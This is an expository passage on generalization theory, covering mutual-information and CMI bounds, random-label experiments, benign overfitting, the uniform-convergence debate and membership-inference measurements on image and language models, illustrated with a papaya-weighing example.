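The buyer wants to predict the weight of a papaya, and her learner returns the average weight in the sample. The loss is the squared error. If weights have variance σ², the expected loss on a new papaya is σ²(1 + 1/n), where the extra σ²/n comes from the error in the average. The expected loss on a papaya in the sample is only σ²(1 − 1/n), because its own weight is included in the average. The expected gap is therefore 2σ²/n. If she predicts d independent measurements of each papaya instead of one weight, the gap is 2σ²d/n, which Bu and colleagues derive for normally distributed data. With one measurement and 1,000 papayas, the gap is 0.2% of the variance.

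The mutual information between a sample of n continuous measurements and their average is infinite. The average has unlimited digits, all determined by the sample, and someone who sees it can rule out all samples except a set of probability zero. The mutual information bound is therefore useless for averaging, one of the oldest and safest procedures in statistics.

The same problem arises for thresholds on softness, although their VC dimension is only 1. A learner that puts its cutoff at the softest tasty papaya in a sample of 1,000 has an average true risk of about 0.1%. If the readings are 64-bit numbers spread evenly over their range, the cutoff contains about 55 bits (38 nats) of information about the sample, and the bound on the gap is 14 percentage points. Measuring softness more finely loosens the bound without changing the risk, and with unlimited digits the information is infinite.

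A cleverer choice of cutoff can help, but only up to a point. Call a learner *consistent* if it makes no errors on its sample whenever some rule in the collection makes none, and *proper* if it always returns a rule from the collection. Bassily and colleagues proved that for every consistent and proper learner of thresholds on N possible readings, there is a distribution on which the learner reveals at least order (log log N)/n² bits. Their argument for learners without random numbers goes like this:

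1. Consider samples in which all but two papayas have the lowest possible reading and are tasty. Of the other two, the one with reading i is tasty and the one with a higher reading j is not. The learner has to put its cutoff between i and j.
2. Write the chosen cutoffs in a table, with a row for each i and a column for each j. If N is 2^k, some row or column contains at least k/2 different cutoffs. The proof splits the readings into a lower and an upper half. By induction, the lower half has a row with many different cutoffs and the upper half has a column with many. The cutoff in the cell where they cross belongs to one half, so it is new to the line whose other cutoffs lie in the opposite half. Each doubling of N therefore adds at least one cutoff.
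3. Suppose that row i is the rich one. Choose a distribution that mixes the lowest reading, the reading i and those k/2 values of j. When the sample has the form in step 1, the cutoff reveals which j was in it, and that is log₂(k/2) bits. Since k is log₂ N, the information grows like log log N.

The factor 1/n² is the chance that a sample has the required form. Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2018), in *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning*, removed it by noticing that a learner gains nothing from the order of its examples, and that shuffling them before training cannot increase the mutual information. They also found collections of VC dimension d for which the information grows like d·log log(N/d). According to the history in *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021), Livni and Moran then dropped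 the requirement that the learner be consistent and proper. They showed that on some distribution, every learner of thresholds either has a large risk or reveals an amount of information that grows with N.

This growth is extremely slow. For 64-bit readings, log₂ log₂ N is 6, so the theorem does not rule out a learner that reveals far less than the earlier learner's 55 bits. The theorem matters more for a general theory, because on an unlimited range of readings, no consistent and proper learner of thresholds has a finite limit on its information that holds for every distribution. Rounding the cutoff to a fixed grid would keep the information low, but some distribution puts all its readings between two neighbouring grid points, where a rounded cutoff would label them all the same. Bassily and colleagues show that if the learner knows how the readings are distributed, information of order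 d·log n is enough for any collection of VC dimension d.

### Little information and rare failures

Mutual information is an average, so a learner for which it is small can still fail badly on rare samples. Bassily and colleagues construct an example. Suppose every papaya on the island is tasty and all readings are equally likely. Before seeing any data, the learner fixes a list of about 4·2^n/n sets, each containing half of the readings. The sets are chosen so that a random sample falls entirely inside one of them with probability between 1/n and 4/n. When that happens, the learner returns a rule that calls papayas tasty only if their readings are in that set. Otherwise it returns the rule that calls everything tasty.

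The training error is always zero, but with 1,000 papayas, between 0.1% and 0.4% of samples lead to a model with a true risk of at least one half. For those samples, the model contains about 1,000 bits of information about the sample. They are so rare that the average over all samples is at most about 4 bits, and the bound on the average gap between training error and true risk is only 3.7 percentage points.

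The same paper gives a guarantee for single samples, with the information measured in bits:

P( |gap| > t ) < ( I(S;W) + 1 ) / ( 2nt² − 1 )

With 4 bits of information and 1,000 papayas, the margin is 22 points at 95% confidence and 50 points at 99%, and there is no guarantee at 99.9%. A holdout of 1,000 papayas has margins of 4.3, 5.1 and 6.2 points at the same levels. The example with the sets shows that a bound based on average information alone cannot do much better, because the chance of failure there shrinks only like 1/n. Steinke and Zakynthinou remark that repeating a learner can almost always raise the confidence, but the guarantee then applies to the repeated procedure, not the original one.

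### Telling training examples from unused ones

The mutual information bound can be infinite for continuous data, because a single papaya's reading can contain infinite information even though it affects the training error by at most 1/n. Mutual information measures how much of the sample someone could reconstruct from the model alone. Steinke and Zakynthinou fixed the problem by instead measuring how well someone could use the model to recognize the sample among other papayas.

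*Conditional mutual information*, or CMI, is defined using n pairs of examples, all drawn from the same distribution. A fair coin toss for each pair decides which of its two examples goes into the training sample, and the learner is trained on the n chosen examples. The others, called *ghosts*, exist only in the analysis, so nobody has to collect them. CMI is the amount of information about the n coin tosses that an observer who sees all 2n examples gains from the trained model. Each toss contains one bit, so CMI is at most n bits, or 0.69n nats. Membership inference, in which researchers guess from a trained network whether an example was in its training sample, is an empirical counterpart.

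A model that stores one papaya's reading to a thousand digits reveals exactly one bit by this measure, because the reading settles one coin toss. The lookup table reveals all n bits and the constant answer "no" reveals none. For losses between 0 and 1, and with CMI in nats, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove:

| expected gap | ≤ √( 2·CMI / n )

expected true risk ≤ 2 × expected training error + 3·CMI / n

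When CMI equals I(S;W), the first bound is twice as wide as the one based on I(S;W), because its proof compares two losses whose difference can range from −1 to 1. For the choice among a million rules, it gives 16.6 points instead of 8.3. However, CMI is never larger than I(S;W), and it is always finite.

The second bound is much better when the training error is near zero, because CMI/n is then no longer under a square root. For models that are simply right or wrong on each example and always have zero training error, Haghifam and colleagues quote a sharper form, in which the expected true risk is at most CMI/(n·ln 2). This is the share of the n coin tosses that the model reveals. If such a model is wrong about either example in a pair, that example must be the ghost, so the mistake reveals the pair's coin toss in full. Mistakes on ghosts happen at a rate equal to the true risk, so a consistent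 learner with a true risk of 10% must reveal at least a tenth of the tosses.

CMI covers most of the older guarantees. The table shows what they imply for 1,000 examples.

| Learner | Limit on CMI, in nats | Value in the example | Limit on the average gap | Limit on average true risk if training error is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable minimizer of training error, VC dimension d | d·ln n + 2 | 8.9 (thresholds, d = 1) | 13 points | 1.3% |
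| Compression to k examples | k·ln(2n) | 30 (rectangle, k = 4) | 25 points | 4.4% |
| Support vector machine on separable data with d features | 2(d + 1)·ln 2 | 4.2 (d = 2) | 9 points | 0.6% |
| Differentially private with parameter ε | ε²n/2 | 5 (ε = 0.1) | 10 points | rarely applies |

The first two rows use the idea behind Vapnik and Chervonenkis's second sample. Once the observer knows all 2n examples, a collection of finite VC dimension can label them in only a limited number of ways, and a compression scheme can keep only a limited number of subsets. The entropy of the model is at most the logarithm of that number. This bound also covers thresholds on continuous readings, which had infinite mutual information.

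The row for VC dimension needs the word "suitable" because, when many cutoffs fit the sample equally well, a learner could choose one whose later digits encode the coin tosses. It would then reveal up to n bits, even though uniform convergence still guarantees a small gap. Steinke and Zakynthinou avoid this by requiring the learner to return the same rule again if someone relabels the data to agree with that rule or adds examples that agree with it. *Evaluated CMI* also avoids the problem, by counting only what the model's losses on the 2n examples reveal. Haghifam and colleagues show that this quantity is at most d·ln(6n) for every learner that chooses from a collection of VC dimension d.

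Steinke and Zakynthinou conjectured that the factor ln n in the first row was unnecessary. Haghifam and colleagues refuted this for proper learners by finding collections for which no function of the VC dimension bounds the CMI. But they removed the factor for some learners, including the support vector machine, to which Langford could not usefully apply the compression bound. Deleting examples that the machine does not need to draw its boundary leaves the boundary unchanged, and this extra stability lowers the CMI limit to 2(d + 1) bits. The resulting risk bound, 2(d + 1)/n, is the best possible apart from a constant factor, but it requires data that a flat boundary separates perfectly.

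Differential privacy with δ above zero limits CMI, though it gives no general limit on mutual information. Unlike differential privacy, CMI does not compose when each step depends on the last, so it does not by itself solve the problem of adaptive reuse.

### A learner that stores one example in a hundred

The following learner shows how loose these bounds can be. It trains on 10,000 labelled papayas, stores the readings and labels of the first 100, and applies a rule fixed in advance to every reading it has not stored. Readings are continuous and never repeat.

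The learner's mutual information with its sample is infinite, because it reproduces 100 continuous readings. Its CMI is exactly 100 bits, or 69.3 nats, because the observer can recognize the 100 stored papayas but learns nothing about the rest. The square-root bound on the average gap is √(2 × 69.3/10,000), or 11.8 points. The other bound limits the average true error to twice the average training error plus 3 × 69.3/10,000, which is about 2.1 points in total if the fixed rule is nearly perfect and the training error is near zero.

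The real gap between true risk and training error is at most 1 percentage point. A new papaya never matches a stored one, so the model's true risk equals the fixed rule's. On the training sample, the model makes the fixed rule's errors on 9,900 papayas and none on the 100 it stored, which are 1% of the sample. If the fixed rule is wrong half the time, the gap is half a point. The sharper bound for zero training error gives 1 point, which is finally the right order of magnitude.

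If the learner could choose which 100 papayas to store after looking at all 10,000, the compression limit on CMI would rise to 990 nats and the square-root bound to 44 points. The limits rise because the choice itself can carry information about the sample, as it did for the compression bounds of the 1980s.

### Information about single examples

The square-root bounds waste much of what they measure, because they take the information about the whole sample at once. Bu and colleagues bound the gap with the information that the model carries about each example separately:

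| expected gap | ≤ average over i of √( I(W; example i) / 2 )

This bound is never worse than the one with I(S;W). For the average of normally distributed papaya weights, the information about any one papaya is ½·ln(n/(n − 1)), about 0.0005 nats for n = 1,000, even though the information about the whole sample is infinite. This bounds the gap by 0.045σ², compared with a true gap of 0.002σ². As n grows, the bound shrinks like 1/√n, while the true gap shrinks like 1/n.

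The same idea applies to *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, which is stochastic gradient descent with random noise added at every step. The noise limits how much a step can reveal about the example it used, and the per-example bound counts only the steps that used that example. For one schedule of steps and noise, this improves an earlier bound by a factor of √(log n). That schedule is much noisier than normal, and Bu and colleagues point out that at typical noise levels the bound does not shrink as the sample grows.

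Bounds that average the information a model holds about each single example also have a proved limit. Harutyunyan and colleagues construct a learner whose model is independent of each training example taken alone, so the per-example bound is zero. The expected gap is also zero, but with probability at least one half, the training error is at least 25 percentage points away from the true risk. The model divides all possible inputs into groups of n, one of which is the training sample. The loss on an input is 0 or 1 depending on a parity computed from its whole group, so all training examples have the same loss. The training error is therefore either 0% or 100%, while the true risk is near 50%.

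Whatever the model, every input is equally likely to have been in the sample, so knowing the model gives no information about any single example. But someone who knows the model and one training example can work out all the others. Positive and negative gaps cancel on average, as they did for the learner that tossed a coin to decide whether to flip its stored labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that no per-example bound can control the typical size of the gap or give a guarantee for a single sample. Information about pairs of examples is enough to control the average squared gap, but it gives only weak guarantees for a single sample.

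### Tighter bounds

*On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) fits most of these bounds into one family. The observer sees n + m examples, of which the learner used n chosen at random, and has to tell which m it left out. With m = 1 this is a leave-one-out test. As m grows without limit, recognizing the sample becomes as hard as reconstructing it without any candidates to choose from, and CMI becomes ordinary mutual information. Splitting the examples into blocks and treating each block separately gives the per-example and per-pair bounds.

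Their test case is again an average, this time of n numbers that are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, with squared loss. The true gap is 2p(1 − p)/n. For p = 0.4 and n = 1,000, their formulas and the standard approximation for the entropy of a count give these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out bound | about 0.58 |
| Bound from information about the whole sample | 0.046 |
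| Bound from information about one example at a time | 0.016 |
| True expected gap | 0.0005 |

The leave-one-out bound never shrinks, because an observer who knows all n + 1 numbers can subtract the sum of the n averaged numbers from the total and see whether the one left out was a 0 or a 1. The unconditional bounds are the best in this case, but for continuous data the whole-sample unconditional bound is infinite. No single choice of m suits every problem, and Lu and colleagues note that searching for the best m is intractable.

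Another way to tighten the bounds is to let the observer see less of the model: only its predictions on the 2n examples, or its losses, or the difference between the two losses in each pair. Each restriction lowers the information. However, Yueksel (2026) proves in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* that on some problems every accurate learner still reveals order n bits through the differences alone, so bounds of the usual form stay large while the gap shrinks. The last version in this series, which reduces the losses to yes-or-no values, describes the gap exactly, and computing it amounts to computing the gap.

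Bounds for single samples have also improved. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) starts from the chance q that a rule has a misleading error on a sample independent of it, which is tiny by Hoeffding's inequality. It proves that, for any factor γ, the chance of a misleading error on the sample the rule was learned from is at most γq plus a correction. For pairs of rule and sample that are more than γ times as likely as they would be under independence, the correction counts only the probability in excess of that multiple, whereas an older inequality counts all of it. If a learner returns each of a million rules equally often, setting γ to a million makes the correction zero and recovers the union bound.

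For the learner that revealed 4 bits on average and failed on at most one sample in 250, setting γ = 1.004 shows that the gap exceeds 10 points with probability at most about 0.4%, whereas the bound based on its average information is 26%. The new inequality also yields a guarantee for differentially private learners with δ above zero. For private learners more generally, *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality* (Liu, Shiu and colleagues, 2026) derives explicit limits on mutual information that are strictly tighter than those from 2021.

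Computing any of these bounds for a real learner requires a value for the information, which depends on the unknown distribution. Bu and colleagues estimated the per-example version for logistic regression with two features by training it on 5,000 independent samples, and their bound followed the real gap as n grew. They add that this method can't consistently estimate the information about the whole sample when n is large, because the number of dimensions grows with n. Scoring those 5,000 models on fresh examples would give the expected gap directly.

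## From 2017: neural networks that fit their sample exactly and still predict well

A *neural network* passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable *parameters*, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. Networks that recognize images commonly have many more parameters than training examples, and training often runs until they make no mistakes on their sample. Nearest neighbour was known decades earlier to fit its whole sample and still predict well. With neural networks this became ordinary practice, and existing bounds on the gap between training error and true risk did not explain it.

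### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained the same networks on images with their true labels and on the same images with every label replaced at random, which left no relation between image and label to learn. Most of the experiments used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, so guessing is right 10% of the time.

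| Network, with no explicit regularization | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three plain layers of 512 units | 1.7 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One plain layer of 512 units | 1.2 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

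All four networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels, so their training error was practically the same whether or not they had learned to predict new images. The result held on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fit 95.2% of the random labels and classified 0.11% of the test images correctly, about the same as guessing.

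Training on random labels used the same settings as training on the true labels and took only a small constant factor longer. The networks could even fit random labels attached to images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fit every label, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

Even a small network can fit any labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters are enough to match any labels on n distinct examples of d numbers each. For their CIFAR10 images, that is about 102,000 parameters. The construction works as follows:

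1. Choose a direction along which all n inputs have different positions, and sort them by position.
2. Give each example its own hidden unit. The unit's output is zero up to a threshold just before that example's position, and rises steadily after it.
3. Set the first unit's weight so that the network fits the first example, then the second unit's weight so that it fits the second, and so on. Later units have no effect on earlier examples, so each fit stays intact.

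### Which bounds the experiment rules out

Some bounds on the gap hold for every distribution and depend only on the class of networks, the learner and the number of examples. Any such bound has the same value for true and random labels, because those three things are the same in both cases. The small Inception network had a gap of 90 points with random labels, so the bound must be at least 90 points. It therefore cannot explain why the gap was only 14 points with true labels.

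The VC dimension and *Rademacher complexity* both lead to bounds of this kind. Rademacher complexity measures how closely, on average, the best-matching rule in a class can agree with random labels. It is near 1 for a class that can fit almost any labels, as the experiment suggests many neural networks can.

Uniform stability fails for a similar reason. Its constant β must hold for every possible sample, including those with random labels. The expected gap between training error and true risk is at most 2β, so a gap of 90 points means that β is at least 0.45. The same β applies when the labels are true.

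The experiment does not rule out bounds that take the data into account. The average in the replace-one identity, mutual information and CMI all depend on the distribution, so they can be small for true labels and large for random ones. A bound may also depend on properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights. The experiment does not affect the holdout guarantee either. If the 10,000 test images are fresh, they certify both networks' true risks to within 1.4 points.

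Explicit regularization does not explain the difference either. On CIFAR10, penalizing large weights and training on randomly cropped images raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. The regularizers mattered more on ImageNet, where they raised accuracy from 59.8% to 77.84%. But a network trained there with a weight penalty and *dropout*, which switches off random units during training, still fit 91% of the random labels. Only AlexNet could not fit random labels with the weight penalty on.

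*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why training cannot be restricting the networks to simple functions, if "simple" means belonging to a small class fixed in advance. A learner confined to such a class would have a small gap between training error and true risk on any data. With random labels, the true risk is at the level of guessing, so the learner's training error would have to be high too, but the networks' training error on random labels was close to zero.

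### When fitting noise does no harm

*Benign overfitting* occurs when a model fits noisy labels exactly, errors included, yet predicts almost as well as the best possible rule. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens for rules that predict a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. With more inputs than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the sample exactly. They studied the set with the smallest sum of squares. Zhang and colleagues had shown that stochastic gradient descent reaches this set if it starts from zero and fits the data.

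Suppose the papaya buyer wants to learn to predict sweetness from a sample of 1,000 papayas, and her tasting scores contain random errors. Softness has a variance of 1 and predicts sweetness. She also records 100,000 other measurements that are unrelated to sweetness, each with a variance of 0.0001.

1. Every papaya has its own pattern of minor measurements. With so many of them, any two patterns are almost at right angles, and their typical overlap is about 0.3%.
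2. The smallest exact fit gives softness nearly the weight it deserves. It absorbs each papaya's tasting error by adding a small multiple of that papaya's minor pattern to the weights.
3. A new papaya overlaps only slightly with each of the 1,000 stored patterns, and the overlaps have random signs. Together they shift the prediction by about 10% of a typical tasting error, which adds about 1% of the noise variance to the squared error.

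For normally distributed measurements, the added squared error is close to n/(p − n − 1) times the noise variance, where p is the number of minor measurements. It depends strongly on p:

| Minor measurements, with 1,000 papayas | Error added by fitting the noise, as a share of the noise variance |
|---|---|
| 1,100 | 1,010% |
| 2,000 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 1% |

The training error is zero in every row. When p is barely larger than n, the minor patterns overlap so much that absorbing the errors requires huge weights, and the predictions are far worse than they would be without the minor measurements. The fall in error as p grows further is the second part of *double descent*, in which test error rises as a model's capacity approaches what is needed to fit the sample, then falls beyond that point.

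More measurements do not always help, because their total variance matters too. With 100 million measurements of variance 0.0001, the total is 10,000, ten times the number of papayas. The exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights relies mostly on these measurements to match sweetness, and the weight on softness shrinks to about a tenth of what it should be.

The general theorem replaces "softness" and "minor measurements" with the variances of the data along its principal directions, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and uses two ways of counting the directions that remain after removing the k largest:

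r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both formulas give their number. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise then adds

noise variance × ( k\*/n + n/R_{k\*} )

to the risk. For overfitting to be benign, both fractions have to be small, and so does r₀/n, which keeps the real signal from shrinking. In the papaya example k\* is 1 and R₁ is 100,000, so the second fraction is 1%.

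If k\* is more than a certain fraction of n, the excess risk never falls below a fixed share of the noise variance. This rules out many cases, including a fixed, infinite list of directions whose variances shrink like 1/k². Among the sequences that Bartlett and colleagues consider for such a list, only those that shrink just fast enough for their sum to be finite are benign. The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the sample size, and a little equal variance in every direction is then enough.

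The theorem also assumes that the average label is exactly a weighted sum of the inputs. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) drops this assumption and finds that the excess risk of the smallest exact fit generally stays above a positive number no matter how many dimensions there are, even when the variances are a textbook case for benign overfitting.

### The dispute over uniform convergence

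After the random-label experiments, several groups derived bounds that depend on the trained network, mostly on the size of its weights and on its *margin*, the amount by which the score of the right class exceeds the next highest. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how these bounds change with the sample size n. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the test error was about 3.3 times lower and the bounds were at least 6.6 times higher. The weights moved further from their starting point as the sample grew, and the bounds increase with that distance. The bounds behaved better when each training step used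 a larger batch of examples.

They then constructed a problem in which uniform convergence fails even though the learner always does well. Every input has a signal part, which determines its label, and a noise part with D random coordinates. The learner takes one gradient step, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). A model's score for an input is positive when the prediction is right. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and D is a million.

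- On a new input, the signal adds 4 to the score, while the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The model is wrong on about 0.004% of new inputs.
- On a training input, the weights already contain that input's own noise, which adds another 32. The score is about 36, so the training error is zero.
- If the noise part of a training input changes sign, its contribution becomes −32. The score is then about −28, so the model gets every such input wrong.

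Reversing all the noise in a sample produces another sample that is exactly as likely. A 95% guarantee may fail on up to 5% of samples, so for at least 90% of samples it must hold on both the sample and its reversal. A uniform convergence bound must cover every model on every sample where the guarantee holds, including a model tested on the reversal of its own training data. That model has 100% error on the reversal but a true risk of practically zero, so the bound must be close to 100 percentage points. This is true even if the class includes only the models that the learner returns on samples where the guarantee holds, all of which predict well.

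A holdout does not have this problem, because a fresh sample has practically no chance of being the reversal of the training data.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in an ordinary two-layer network trained to tell apart points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1. They moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The new set had the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it, even with about 60,000 training points. Yet its error on random test points kept falling as the sample grew. They conjecture that training finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many small irregularities near the training points. Their results concern two-sided bounds and do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization.

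Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. They compare the model with a *surrogate*, a second model related to the first, and split the gap into three parts:

gap of the model = (true risk of the model − true risk of the surrogate) + (gap of the surrogate) + (training error of the surrogate − training error of the model)

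Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term, and other arguments can handle the rest. In the example with a million noise coordinates, one could use the model with its noise weights set to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter had noted that this simpler model has useful bounds, but objected that the bounds do not fully explain why the original model works.

For linear regression, Negrea and colleagues analyze the smallest exact fit to the noisy labels through a surrogate, the smallest exact fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. They prove that uniform convergence fails for any class chosen to contain the original fit, but holds for a class formed by the surrogates under the same conditions that Bartlett and colleagues need for benign overfitting. An earlier version of the paper claimed slightly weaker conditions, but Alexander Tsigler found an error.

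The two papers therefore agree that uniform convergence applied directly to the trained model can fail. This surrogate helps explain why the model predicts well, but nobody can compute it from a sample, because that would require knowing the labels without their noise.

### Bounds for compressed networks

Langford's bound for short descriptions applies to neural networks, but it is useful only if the description is very short. With 50,000 examples, the margin falls below 100 points only if the description takes fewer than about 144,000 bits. The small Inception network has 1.6 million parameters, which take 53 million bits at 32 bits each, so the margin would be about 1,900 points. If someone could compress the network to 5,800 bits, the margin would be 20 points.

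Such a bound can differ between true and random labels. Anyone who has the images and a network that fits their random labels exactly can recover all 50,000 labels, which contain 166,000 bits. No language fixed in advance can describe such networks in fewer bits on average, so the bound is useless for them, as it should be when the gap between training error and true risk is 90 points. A network trained on true labels may be much more compressible, because the images largely determine the labels.

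In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed informative bounds on the true risk of networks with random noise in their weights and many more parameters than training examples. Arora, Ge and colleagues derived bounds for compressed networks in 2018. Nagarajan and Kolter note that these guarantees cover only the modified network, and that extending them to the original is difficult. They suspect that compression works because it removes the small irregularities that cause uniform convergence to fail.

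A compressed network that always gives the same answers as the original has the same true risk, so a bound on the compressed network's risk also applies to the original. If the two sometimes disagree, their true error rates differ by at most the rate of disagreement. Estimating that rate takes fresh inputs but no labels, which is an advantage over an ordinary holdout when labels are expensive.

### The 2026 debate

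In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory is emerging of how networks train, what they represent internally and how well they perform. A skeptical review on the forum LessWrong led to a series of posts about why earlier theory had disappointed. One post, from April 25, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) carried, described the table of random-label results as having "rocked the field of deep learning theory".

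The follow-up, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, uses "deep learning theory" to mean only the attempt to explain neural networks by extending the bounds of statistical learning theory to them. It grants that the random-label paper left room for bounds that depend on the data, and credits Nagarajan and Kolter with the decisive argument against those. In reply, one reader recommended Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, which argues that PAC-Bayes and bounds like Langford's already account for the behaviour of neural networks.

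Days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the same writer partly retracted the criticism. The writer praises work on infinitely wide networks, which has produced a practical way to transfer training settings from small networks to large ones, but still calls the two papers "genuinely damning" for uniform convergence and the older PAC-Bayes bounds. Commenters disagreed over *singular learning theory*, in which simpler functions take up more of the parameter space. One objection was that it describes an idealized Bayesian learner, not stochastic gradient descent.

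Taken alone, the random-label experiment rules out only bounds that give the same number for every set of labels. It doesn't rule out bounds for compressed networks, which can change with the labels. Nagarajan and Kolter's examples are a more serious problem because a whole method of proof, uniform convergence, fails on them. But the examples are specific problems and don't show that the method fails for every network in use.

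### Membership tests and the gap

Generalization bounds can use a learner's dependence on its sample to limit the gap between training error and true risk. Researchers also measure that dependence directly in trained networks with membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given example was in the training set. It is the practical counterpart of conditional mutual information (CMI).

The simplest test relies on the fact that models tend to have a lower loss on their training examples. In 2018 Yeom and colleagues related its success to the gap. For losses between 0 and 1, the test guesses "member" with probability 1 minus the loss. If the loss counts errors, that means guessing "member" whenever the model is right. Then:

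- The share of training examples it labels "member" is 1 − training error.
- The share of fresh examples it labels "member" is 1 − true risk.
- The difference between the shares, known as the test's *advantage*, is true risk − training error, which is the gap.

The equality holds exactly on average. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this test would be right 57% of the time for the small Inception network trained on true labels and 95% for the one trained on random labels.

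A large gap therefore always makes members detectable, but members can also be detectable when the gap is small, because a small gap limits only this particular test. Suppose a model gives every papaya the same label as some fixed rule, but reports 90% confidence for papayas in its sample and 89% for all others. Its gap in error rate is zero on average, yet the confidence identifies every member. In a less artificial case, the learner that stored one papaya in a hundred had a gap of at most 1 point, but a test that recognizes the stored papayas would be right about each one. Baidoo and Diboo (2026) argue in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* that average scores hide such cases, in which members and non-members differ little on average but a lot in the tail.

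Membership tests can't replace a holdout for measuring the gap. Measuring a test's success rate requires known non-members from the same distribution, and those are fresh data, which would give the gap directly. The tests are useful because they detect dependence on the training sample that the gap does not reflect.

### Measurements on image models

Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, tested more than 1,000 networks of the same design, all trained on the same 30,000 CIFAR images. They used a strong membership inference test, which compares a network's behaviour on an example with that of other networks trained with and without that example. They measured the share of training examples the test identifies when it wrongly flags only 0.1% of other examples. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

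Detection generally rose with the gap, but networks with the same gap differed by up to ten times, and networks with the same test accuracy by up to 100 times. Some of their individual results differ even more:

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training to the end | 100% | 76.55% | 23.5 points | 19.56% |
| Images mirrored and partly blanked out | 98.9% | 81.43% | 17.5 points | 4.61% |
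| Plain training, stopped early | 86% | 68.3% | 17.7 points | 0.16% |
| All forms of image alteration combined | 94.94% | 89.15% | 5.8 points | 0.18% |

The second and third networks have almost the same gap, but the test found 29 times as many members of the second one's sample. It found about equally few members of the third and fourth networks' samples, although one gap is three times the other. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the gap predicts detection better than test accuracy does. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues found that networks with similar gaps could differ in vulnerability by up to 100 times, and that more accurate networks were more vulnerable. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that those networks had different training sets, some with examples that are easier to detect.

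### Measurements on language models

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. For each experiment they fixed a collection of web texts and trained each model on a random half of it, so members and non-members came from the same distribution. They trained over 4,000 models for comparison, each on up to 50 million texts.

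They scored the test by its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. When the models saw each text once and had 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a standard recipe, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. A model with 85 million parameters had the highest AUC, and the model with a billion parameters had an AUC of 0.553.

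Repeated passes over the training data made its members easier to detect. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its data, but 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. For a model with 140 million parameters, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. With a fixed amount of data, members were easier to detect when the model was larger.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easy a text was to detect as a member of the training sample and how easy it was to extract from the model. Of the 1,000 texts that the test ranked as the most likely members for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. Hayes and colleagues then gave the model the beginning of each text and calculated the probability that it would continue the text word for word. Even the member that was easiest to extract would take more than 230,000 attempts for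 a 90% chance of success.

### How much a language model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage in bits. A text can be encoded in fewer bits when a model assigns it a higher probability. They define *unintended memorization* as the bits the trained model saves beyond those saved by a reference model of the general distribution, which excludes savings from ordinary knowledge of the language.

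"How much do language models memorize?" (2025) measured the capacity of models by training them on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 704 bits. As the sample grew, the total a model stored rose and then levelled off at an amount proportional to its number of parameters. Models with 16-bit parameters stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, and those with 32-bit parameters stored 3.83, so doubling the precision hardly increased storage. One model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. These figures are lower limits on capacity, because training may not find the best way to use the parameters.

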